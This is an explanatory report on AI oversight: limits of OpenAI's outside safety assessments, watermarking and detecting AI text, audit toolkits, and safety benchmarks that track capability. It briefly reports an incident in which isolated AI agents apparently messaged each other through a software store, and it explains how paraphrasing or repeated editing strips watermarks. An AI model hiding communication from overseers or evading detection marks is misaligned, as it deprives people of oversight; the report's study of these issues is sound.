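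Most critics compare the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages on Slack. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI itself describes METR's assignment as less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure close to what an employee studying the same questions would have. (The parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI.)

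Critics were already suspicious before the announcement because OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they were fired for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but the company disputes this. Korbak had been the technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. He now thinks Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly.

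The dismissals could affect the assessments, whoever is right about them. Balesni says that former colleagues are afraid to speak to outsiders. An employee who knows of a problem has to weigh the risk of raising it, and that risk is larger because Apollo must report unauthorised approaches. An assessor may end up hearing only from people who know that OpenAI chose them.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, argues that they have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this access includes source code, training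 data and monitoring systems.

The critics are right that the assessments fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, despite having good reason to be polite about OpenAI, states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. But OpenAI has the better argument about whether the assessments are worth doing. Apollo does not need to see every Slack channel to find out whether a training run rewarded deception, and a company with valuable secrets has good reasons to expand access gradually. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He welcomes the assessments because OpenAI allowed them voluntarily, but says that they do not meet the pledge.

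The narrow scopes do more harm when none of them covers a problem. Before July, few people would have thought to commission a study of whether isolated agents could talk to each other through a software store. An employee might have come across the messages by accident or heard a colleague mention them. An assessor with a fixed list of models, records and contacts is much less likely to find a problem outside that list.

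### Workspace, time, money and legal protection

Embedded assessors need a secure place to work and enough computing power. Transluce will use devices and office space that OpenAI provides, so that unreleased models and confidential records stay under OpenAI's control. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI first let the team process 40 million tokens a minute and eventually raised the limit to 400 million. Without the increase, the team could have examined much less of the data in the time it had. The host therefore influences how thorough an assessment is even after the host has handed over the evidence.

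Time is the easiest condition for outsiders to compare. AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra, but according to AEF-1, evaluators often need 20. A finding of no problems after four days deserves much less weight than the same finding after 20.

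Extra time allowed the Hugging Face investigators to correct a mistake. During their first two visits, they thought that "PHASEONE", a word all over the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they might have published the mistake.

A standard such as AEF-1 can show when a company grants assessors fewer than 20 days, provided that assessors report their conditions in the same way each time, but it can't force the company to grant more. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot. The pilot's six weeks come to about 30 business days before subtracting holidays. That is more than the standard's 20, but reviewing a company's whole set of alignment tests is also a bigger job than testing one model for one kind of danger.

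Funding is harder to arrange. CNBC describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, and quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying the field needs "a viable business model". The Hugging Face team used about $67,000 of free computing a day. At that rate, a six-week assessment would use about $2 million of computing. Most assessments involve less data and should cost less, but a small non-profit would still struggle to pay for them without help from the company it is assessing.

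There are few good ways to pay outside assessors. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture could support a large team, but they make the assessor dependent on the company it assesses. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, which protects their independence but limits how many companies they can cover. The two arrangements differ greatly in funding, as Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A government could end the assessors' financial dependence on developers by charging every large developer a fee and paying the assessors itself, but it would then have to decide who was qualified.

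Assessors and their sources also need legal protection. An assessor's right to publish an unwelcome finding currently depends on the contract it negotiated with the company. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people within the company. Private assessors such as Apollo and METR are neither, so an employee who takes the same concern to them may have less protection than one who takes it to the state's attorney general.

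### From invitation to obligation

A legal duty would settle some of these questions. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but not to use outside evaluators. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to internal testing, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

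Europe's rule can therefore look mandatory or optional depending on which text one reads. A company that has signed the Code has committed to outside assessment, with two exceptions, while a company that has not signed may try to satisfy the Act in another way. The second exception could matter a great deal while the field consists of a few small non-profits. The Code also covers outside assessment after release, and METR's (2025) template for helping companies follow the Code includes independent external assessors under post-release monitoring.

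California has concentrated on disclosure and on the auditors themselves. Under SB 53, large developers must report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but they can comply by reporting that none did. The 2025 text of another bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out AI audits that state law requires. The public would then have somewhere to report bad auditors, but the bill itself would not require any company to be audited. An early version of a third bill, SB 813, offered an incentive instead. The state would approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. The risk is that developers would look for the most lenient certifier, since they would get the same legal protection from any of them.

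New York City's hiring law shows that requiring companies to commission an audit can achieve little by itself. A law for frontier developers would also have to set the minimum access and time, specify who receives the full findings, and give someone the authority to act on them. Transluce can take access disputes to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, but its terms give it no power to delay a release.

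Public authorities can already demand evidence without a company's consent, though usually only after something has gone wrong. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the leading AI companies, and in November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A court can order OpenAI to hand over records that the company would not show an embedded assessor. But a lawsuit can take years, whereas an assessor inside the company might find the next problem while the model is still in training.

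## Marking and detecting AI-generated text and images

Assessors inside an AI company can ask for its records, but someone who comes across an essay or a photograph usually has only the item itself to examine. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark what their generative AI systems produce, so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Legislators adopted this requirement before engineers knew how reliably they could mark text. Reuel and colleagues observed that watermarks had become popular with policymakers, although it was unclear whether current methods could do what policymakers wanted or would keep working as AI improved.

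### Guessing, watermarking and signing

A style detector uses how a text reads or an image looks to guess whether a person or an AI made it. Developers train it on examples of human and AI work. It needs no help from AI companies, so people can try it on the output of any model. But people and AIs sometimes write alike, so the detector will mistake some human writing for AI writing and some AI writing for human writing.

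A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company places in its model's output, often during generation. Someone with the right key can then test for it. In an image the pattern is in the pixels, and in a recording it is in the sound frequencies. According to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, image watermarks such as Google DeepMind's SynthID can survive cropping, compression and screenshots.

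Signed provenance data is a record, stored inside a file, of where the content came from. The company that makes the record adds a digital signature, which no longer matches if someone alters the record. The most common standard is C2PA, and its records are known as Content Credentials. A valid signature is strong evidence that the named company's system processed the file. But the record is separate from the picture, so a screenshot or a converted copy may lose it. Text pasted from a chatbot cannot carry such a record.

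### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a simple design that works one token at a time:

1. Before the model picks a token, a secret rule uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The division looks random to anyone who does not know the rule.
2. The software raises the model's scores for the green tokens, so the model picks them more often.
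3. To check a text, a detector uses the same rule to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens.

A person who does not know the rule will pick green tokens about as often as chance predicts. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, a human text of *T* tokens should contain about γT green ones. If the detector counts *g*, the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. A human would use 100 on average, so z = 30 / √50, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which human text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000. Human text that repeats a phrase many times could exceed it more often, so they recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

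Short text is hard to mark because chance matters more in a small sample. If 65 per cent of the tokens are green, as in the example, the score is 8.5 for 800 tokens but only 2.1 for 50. To reach 4, a 50-token text would need 40 green tokens, and forcing the model to produce that many could make the writing worse.

Predictable text is hard to watermark because the model has few likely words to choose from. After "Barack", the next word is almost always "Obama", whichever of the watermark's lists it is on. The same is true of much computer code and of passages that a model has memorised. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their watermark on about 500 texts of 200 tokens from a small model and detected 98.4 per cent of them. All of the roughly eight misses were in the most predictable quarter of the sample.

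Editing weakens the mark gradually. If someone replaces half of a marked text with their own words, the green share falls from 65 per cent to about 57.5 per cent. A 200-token text would then score about 2.1 and escape detection, but an 800-token text would still score 4.2. Thorough paraphrasing or translation can remove the mark altogether.

### Why a flag can be wrong

In January 2023 OpenAI released a free classifier that guessed from a text's style whether AI had written it, then withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the classifier caught 26 per cent of the AI-written texts in a set of difficult English examples and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the human-written ones. It was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters.

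Suppose a teacher runs 1,000 essays through this classifier, and AI wrote 100 of them. The classifier flags 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the 900 human ones, so AI wrote only 26 of the 107 flagged essays, or about 24 per cent. The lack of a flag is also weak evidence that a person wrote an essay, because AI wrote 74 of the 893 unflagged essays, or 8.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all the essays.

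A watermark with the error rates from 2023 would do far better. If all 100 AI essays came from the watermarked model, the detector would catch about 98 of them and would almost certainly flag none of the human-written essays.

But a watermark detector shows only that a model processed the text, which may not be what the teacher wants to know. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg makes this point about the watermark that Anthropic now puts in text from its Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who write a press release themselves and then use Claude to tidy it up or translate it. The release could then carry an AI mark.

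Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 students had Claude write their essays, and another 200 wrote their own and had Claude translate them into English. A detector that never missed a mark would flag all 300 essays, but Claude would have composed only a third of them. That is not much better than the 24 per cent from OpenAI's classifier, even though the detector made no technical errors. Light proofreading is less likely to cause this problem, because a model that mostly copies its input chooses few words that could carry the mark.

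### Claude's watermark

Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, an open-source method from Google DeepMind. SynthID-Text also uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to favour some words, but does so by changing the source of randomness the model uses to choose between suitable words. Anthropic found no loss of quality in its own tests, and CMOtech UK reports that the company also cites Google DeepMind research in which users rated marked and unmarked text about equally.

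There is much less public evidence about how well the mark works. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that detection may fail on text that is very short, heavily edited, paraphrased or translated. For six older models, the mark may also be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. The page gives no detection or false-positive rates.

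Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, examined whether someone without the key could confirm that Claude's text carries a watermark. He used a test published by Gloaguen and colleagues in 2025, in which a model is prompted many times to copy a phrase ending in certain digits and then choose one of four words, such as fruit names. A watermark should make the model choose particular words more often after particular digits, however the phrase begins. The test detected SynthID-Text in a small open model that Desyatirikov had watermarked himself. He then tried ten versions of the test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as marked, and none detected a watermark.

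One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the tokens just before it have already appeared together. If Anthropic's version also counts tokens in the user's prompt, asking Claude to copy a phrase would switch off the watermark in the text that the test checks. Desyatirikov showed that this can happen in the open model, but he does not know whether it happens in Claude.

He then redesigned the test so that the model had to write out a long number in a new form. This time the digits shifted Fable's choices by 0.57 on a probability scale, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. He still counted the result as inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance, because Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests and the refusals clustered around certain digits. An open model with no watermark also showed a shift of 0.59. After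 Anthropic started marking the other two Claude models, one of them showed a shift like Fable's without any refusals. Claude's watermark is therefore probably real, but it took an expert a great deal of work to reach even this tentative conclusion.

A regulator with access to Anthropic's detector could test it more easily, by generating texts with Claude, collecting human texts from before AI writing tools existed, and counting the detector's errors on both. But to be 95 per cent confident that the false-positive rate is below 3 in 100,000, the regulator would need to test about 100,000 human texts and find no false positives.

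### What the law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, which supply AI systems, to make their systems' text, images, audio and video detectable as AI-generated, and to tell people when they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. Deployers, which use AI systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes, along with AI-generated text that they publish on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) notes that checking only spelling and grammar does not count as review. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

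These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, with one exception. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market, as the law firm William Fry explains in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Nobody has to mark content from before August.

The Act requires marking methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turns these requirements into more specific commitments. The Code is voluntary, but about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) reports that the Commission has accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance.

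Signatories to the Code generally have to put both signed metadata and a watermark in images, audio and video. Loose text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Signatories must watermark any loose text longer than 200 tokens, even though, according to the Code, the watermark may be less reliable than in very long text. Style detectors are optional because the experts who drafted the Code did not think these detectors were mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

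| Duty | Available technique | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Mark images, audio and video | Signed metadata and a watermark | Good evidence when a mark is present; the watermark may survive when the metadata does not |
| Mark loose text of more than 200 tokens | Watermark | Good evidence for long, varied text; weak for predictable or heavily rewritten text |
| Let others detect the marks | Each provider's own detector | Identifies that provider's output, but not text or images from unmarked models |
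| Label deepfakes and some published text | Visible label | Informs the audience if the publisher cooperates; a regulator may struggle to prove that a label is missing |

The Commission exempts some of the hardest cases from its marking requirement. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the exemptions include short outputs (such as captions), computer code, translations and standard editing. Short outputs and code are difficult to watermark, and translation and editing are the uses most likely to put an AI mark on a person's own work. But Anthropic marks all text from its supported models, so a translation can carry a mark even though the law does not require one.

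California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, is narrower. It covers images, video and audio but not text, and applies to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed hidden disclosures, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028. Leaving out text avoids the least reliable kind of marking, but the law doesn't help teachers or editors who want to check a piece of writing.

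### The case for requiring marks early

A company has little reason to be the only one watermarking text, since customers may prefer a rival whose text cannot be traced. A law that applies to all companies removes this disadvantage. The EU's law seems to have had this effect. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested commercial AI services for their 2025 study, none of the providers had said they watermarked text. By December 2026, Anthropic was marking text from 19 models worldwide, some released well before the law took effect. It describes this as compliance with the EU's rules.

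A legal duty can also push companies towards common standards. A teacher checking an essay against 20 providers may now need 20 detectors, and their errors add up. If each wrongly flags 1 per cent of human essays, and the errors are independent, about 18 per cent of human essays will get at least one false flag. If each wrongly flags 3 in 100,000, the total falls to 0.06 per cent. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work together, according to Media News' *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* (2026). A shared tool would be safe to use only if every provider kept its false positive rate very low.

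The Code also lets a signatory replace the required techniques if it proves that an alternative works at least as well. There are no recognised benchmarks for this yet, so for now companies may rely on their own documented tests, which regulators can review. The lack of an agreed, independent test is the weakest part of the arrangement, because the law requires reliability.

### The case against

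The main risk for individuals is a false accusation, either because the detector made an error or because someone misread a correct result. The Code tries to limit this risk by letting providers restrict their text detectors to verified experts. But the Code counts schools and universities as experts, and many accusations are likely to occur there.

Restricting access to a detector improves security, because anyone with unlimited use of it could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. But it may also prevent people accused of using AI from checking the evidence themselves.

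False assurance is a more general problem. Suppose again that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 texts, but only 50 of those came from marked models. An excellent detector would flag 49 of those 50. AI would have written 51 of the 951 unflagged texts, so a reader who took the absence of a mark as proof of human authorship would be wrong about 5 per cent of the time. If people who want to deceive others move to unmarked models, the error rate will be higher among the texts that matter most.

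Such models will remain easy to find. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on Article 50 that open-source AI systems have to comply, but that the duty does not cover a model released without a system around it. The Commission only encourages developers of such models to build in marks. Someone can download one, run it at home and produce text with no watermark. The law therefore makes it much easier to identify the output of ordinary users of large commercial services than that of a determined propagandist.

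More labels may not help the public either. Google signed the Code but, according to Hamit, warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people.

The case for acting early is stronger for images, audio and video, because one technique can work when the other fails. The duty is a reasonable way to get companies to build and improve watermarks for text, but the results are not yet a sound basis for punishing anyone.

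### Decisions that use the marks

Online platforms make the most use of marks so far. Hamit reports that Meta adds an "AI Info" label to Facebook and Instagram posts when it detects a standard signal or when the poster discloses using AI. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, using creators' disclosures, its own detection systems, Content Credentials and invisible watermarks. This figure doesn't measure how many of the labels are correct. A platform can tolerate more errors than a school can, because a wrong label on a holiday video does little harm.

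If a picture carries a valid Content Credential from an AI company, a newspaper has good reason not to run it as a news photograph until someone has explained where it came from. A missing credential does not show that a picture is authentic, so the editor still has to contact the photographer or look for other pictures of the same event.

A school could similarly treat a watermark as a reason to ask a student for drafts or to discuss the essay. Anthropic warns that a detected mark is not fully conclusive. OpenAI likewise told users in 2023 not to make its classifier their main basis for a decision.

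## Broad tool programmes and what became of them

A watermark detector checks only whether a particular company's model processed a text. Governments, companies and charities have also published hundreds of tools with the broader aim of making AI "trustworthy", including ethical principles, checklists, fairness software and methods for explaining what a model did. Many of these tools were not designed to inform a particular decision, and researchers have since tried to find out how good they are and who uses them.

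### Unsuitable measures in official toolkits

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, reviewed more than 30 governance tools and related pieces of guidance from 13 national jurisdictions. It concentrated on tools that governments and international bodies publish, such as a scoring questionnaire from Canada and testing software from Singapore. More than 38 per cent of the tools mentioned, recommended or used the four-fifths rule or the explanation methods SHAP or LIME, all of which researchers had criticised as unreliable or unsuited to the task.

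The 38 per cent includes tools that only mention one of these measures, so fewer may recommend them. But people who take a tool from a government website will probably assume that someone has checked it, and Kaye and Dixon found that some publishers had not. At least 12 items with the same problem appeared in a large AI tool catalogue run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

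The four-fifths rule is the rough check behind New York City's hiring audits, but some fairness software applies it outside hiring and outside the United States. Some of this software also adjusts a model until it passes. Suppose a disease affects 10 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of another. A perfect screening test would flag the groups at those rates, a ratio of 0.5. To raise the ratio to the rule's threshold of 0.8, the software would have to make the test flag healthy people or miss sick ones.

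SHAP (Shapley Additive exPlanations) treats a model's inputs as players in a team game and divides the model's output for one case among them. Each input's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could join the game.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many small random changes to one case and records how the model's output responds. It then fits a simple linear model to the results and uses that model as the explanation.

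A small example shows how SHAP works and how it can mislead. Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 50 with no information about an applicant. Her income alone would raise the score to 70, her savings alone would raise it to 60, and both together raise it to 90. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 25. Savings gets the other 15 of the 40 points added. Now suppose the lender's data has a second column that repeats the income figure. SHAP splits the credit for income between the two columns, which get about 11.7 points each, while savings gets 16.7. Savings now looks like the most important factor, although nothing about the applicant or her score has changed. Whoever sets up the analysis has to decide which columns to treat as separate inputs, and that decision can change the explanation.

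LIME relies on random changes, so running it twice on the same case can give two different explanations. Both LIME and SHAP also describe a complicated model with a much simpler one, which may fit badly. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the scores meant, and some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular.

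The methods are still useful despite these problems. A developer who wants to know why a model makes odd predictions can use SHAP for clues and then test them. The problems matter when a lender gives SHAP scores to a rejected applicant as the reason for the decision, or when a regulator accepts them as proof that the lender understands its model. Six of the tools that national governments had published referred to SHAP, LIME or both.

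Kaye and Dixon want publishers to label each tool with its developer, its funders, any test results, and the situations in which people should and shouldn't use it. They also urge the OECD to develop its catalogue into a model of good practice. Chile's rules for buying AI go further. They require officials to evaluate the fairness metrics themselves, and the public body buying a system, rather than the vendor, must decide which metrics are suitable.

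### DARPA's programme on explanation

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had already funded a much larger attempt to build AI systems that could explain their outputs. Its explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to help people understand AI systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them. Eleven teams built systems, and another team studied the psychology of explanation. The systems were for analysts deciding which of an AI's findings to follow up and operators deciding when to rely on an autonomous machine.

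DARPA required the teams to test their explanations on people, which the makers of many explanation tools never do. In their 2021 retrospective, *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues report that about 12,700 people took part in the studies. Participants preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need one. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and those that took a lot of effort to follow could make performance worse.

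A developer who only asked users whether they liked an explanation would therefore have learned little about whether it worked. The retrospective concludes that no solution suits everyone, because different users need different explanations. DARPA collected the programme's software and papers in a public toolkit, but the findings about users may be more valuable than the software. They imply that someone who wants an explanation tool should first specify who will use it and for what task, which a general toolkit leaves out.

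### Where 390 audit tools cluster

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues collected 390 tools that people use, or could use, to audit AI systems, and sorted them by audit stage. They also interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, newsrooms and universities.

| Stage of the audit | Tools | Example |
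|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | 184 | Statements of principle and checklists |
| Analysing performance | 116 | SHAP and fairness software |
| Finding harms | 43 | Databases of AI incidents |
| Collecting data | 42 | Software that operates a web browser automatically |
| Pressing for change | 13 | An app that helps delivery drivers avoid bad offers |
| Getting access to company models and data | 12 | A company's controlled interface for outside researchers |
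| Communicating results | 2 | Software that displays a dataset visually |

The counts add up to more than 390, apparently because some tools serve several stages. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives slightly higher counts for most stages, but the pattern is clear in both sets. Organisations have written 75 statements of principle, but Ojewale and colleagues found only two tools for explaining an audit's results to the public. Only 8 per cent of the tools for setting standards included any code or data.

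The search was mostly in English and found mostly Western tools, so it probably missed tools from elsewhere. A count of tools also exaggerates some gaps, because an auditor can explain results in an ordinary report without special software. But the interviews suggest the gap in access is real. One auditor wanted "something to force people to give me their data", which no toolkit can provide. Others had relied on data feeds from Reddit and Twitter until the companies began charging high prices for them.

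Practitioners had several reasons for not using existing tools. Some tools could not handle the amount of data a large platform produces. Others would have complicated a job that auditors could do more easily with a few scripts of their own. Some auditors doubted that the methods were valid, and others worried that nobody was maintaining the software. One auditor who tested algorithms for their own organisation preferred a system their team had built, because colleagues couldn't simply go elsewhere for a different answer and the team's findings therefore carried more weight.

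Auditors also spent much of their time on work for which Ojewale and colleagues found no specialised tools. One government auditor said that 90 per cent of the job was working out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant and how they fitted together. Developers tend to build tools for the parts of an audit that interest them, such as measuring fairness, so auditors do the tedious parts by hand. Developers would probably have built different tools if they had watched a few audits first.

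### The risks of building without a decision in view

A new tool may go unused, though the evidence on this risk is mixed. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners in which 62 per cent had used existing tools, so general toolkits do find users. But only 7 per cent followed a standardised framework for the whole audit, despite the large supply of frameworks. An unused checklist does little direct harm, and the people who wrote it may have learned something. The main loss is what the money and staff time could have produced instead, such as maintenance for a tool that people already relied on.

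A popular tool with a weak measure can do more damage, because officials may copy the measure into guidance and then into rules. The four-fifths rule moved the other way, from an official guideline into software, without its caveats. Regulators treat it only as a first check. In 2019 researchers examined 18 vendors of automated hiring assessments. Three explicitly mentioned the rule, and several claimed to test their models for bias and correct any they found.

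Credit scoring gives some support to the usual defence of weak measures, which is that they are better than none and regulators can improve them later. Lenders had used credit scores for about 20 years before governments began to regulate them in the 1970s, and people in many countries can now dispute errors and have them corrected. But those protections came from laws about the scores, with officials to enforce them. People usually have no such protections against a fairness score from a free toolkit, and someone harmed by a bad score may not even know that it exists.

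Monitoring tools can also become surveillance tools, as Reuel and colleagues warned about chips that report on their owners. Fairness tools pose a milder version of this problem, because an auditor checking whether a system treats groups differently needs to know people's race, age or other sensitive characteristics, and someone has to store that information. Kaye and Dixon point to partial solutions, including methods that measure fairness while protecting individual records, and the special rules under which national statistics offices already handle sensitive data. These work best when the builder knows in advance which data the decision requires, while a tool meant to answer any future question gives its operator a reason to collect everything.

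Technical tools can also hide political choices. There are many definitions of fairness, and a system that satisfies one may violate another. A programmer who picks a default has partly decided how the system treats people, often without telling them. Ojewale and colleagues cite research which found that ethics toolkits presented ethics as technical work for individual practitioners and ignored who had the power to change the system. They give the example of software that claims to predict "criminality" from personal data. An auditor could measure its accuracy without asking whether anyone should build it, and the company could then advertise that it had passed an audit.

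Measurement can also help with political choices, since citizens can't easily object to a disparity that nobody has measured. This works if the tool's maker states the choice openly and leaves it to someone with the authority to make it, as Chile's rules are meant to ensure.

### Safety scores that measure general ability

AI safety researchers face a related problem, because a model can improve on a safety test simply by becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happens. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

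They first gave each model a score for general ability. They put the results of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests into a table *B*, and rescaled each test so that its average was 0 and its variance 1. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, which statisticians call the first principal component, PC₁. A model's ability score is its row in the table multiplied by those weights:

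ability score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the test results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by ability and by their score on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to score worse on the safety test.

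| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
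| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The ability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average, less than the top four safety tests correlated with general ability. A company that trained a larger model could expect better scores on all four safety tests without doing any safety work.

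An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit. But a funder who wants to make AI safer than it would otherwise become should look for problems that do not shrink as models become more capable. Sycophancy looks like a good candidate, since it got worse. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, because a test that measures nothing in particular would also have a low correlation.

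The same argument does not count against tests of dangerous abilities. AISI's simulated networks are meant to measure what a model can do, so a more capable model should score higher. The mistake is to present a test of ability as a test of safety. Ren and colleagues give the example of a set of questions in the BBQ bias test whose answers are clear from the text. The test's makers included them only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, and scores on them have a correlation of 0.77 with ability, but Google DeepMind reported those scores as a safety result.

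Small choices in scoring can determine which kind of test a benchmark is. Ren and colleagues studied measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, a common measure called the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

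Later work on AI agents found similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four agent-safety tests, with up to 22 models on each. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

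F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge that share is 0.527, so the model's F1 score would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all of them could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A developer who chose a model by its F1 score could therefore choose one that can't distinguish them at all.

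Wang and colleagues also found that three of the tests ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Yet the model recognised only 4 per cent of the safe records in R-Judge as safe. AgentHarm's main score does not reflect whether the agent refused, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that declines. A company checking whether customers can misuse a model today may accept either failure or refusal, but only refusal is likely to last as the model improves.

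Wang and colleagues nearly drew a false conclusion themselves from a small sample. Across seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per test and used models from 2024 and 2025, so their rankings are a poor guide to current models, but the lesson about small samples still applies.

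Averaging many tests into one safety score makes these problems harder to see. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks into a score that people commonly read as a measure of model safety. It notes that a dataset can target a real quality, such as refusing harmful requests, and still fail to distinguish between the models being compared.

Evaluation research may also speed up AI development. Ren and colleagues argue that this has happened in scalable oversight, the study of how humans can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers test their methods on difficult question sets such as GPQA, where scores correlate at 0.78 with general ability, so a method that raises those scores may do little more than make models better at answering questions. People also increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for work on improving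 models' mathematics. Defenders reply, fairly, that humans will need some way to check very capable systems, even if the same methods make those systems more useful. But oversight research is still a poor candidate for safety funding unless its results also show that people catch more of a model's errors.

### The case for breadth

Supporters of broad programmes can reply that nobody knows which questions will matter in three years. Selenium, for example, is a general tool for automating web browsers, but auditors use it to simulate users and record what a platform shows them. A funder that supported only tools tied to a named governance decision would never have paid for it.

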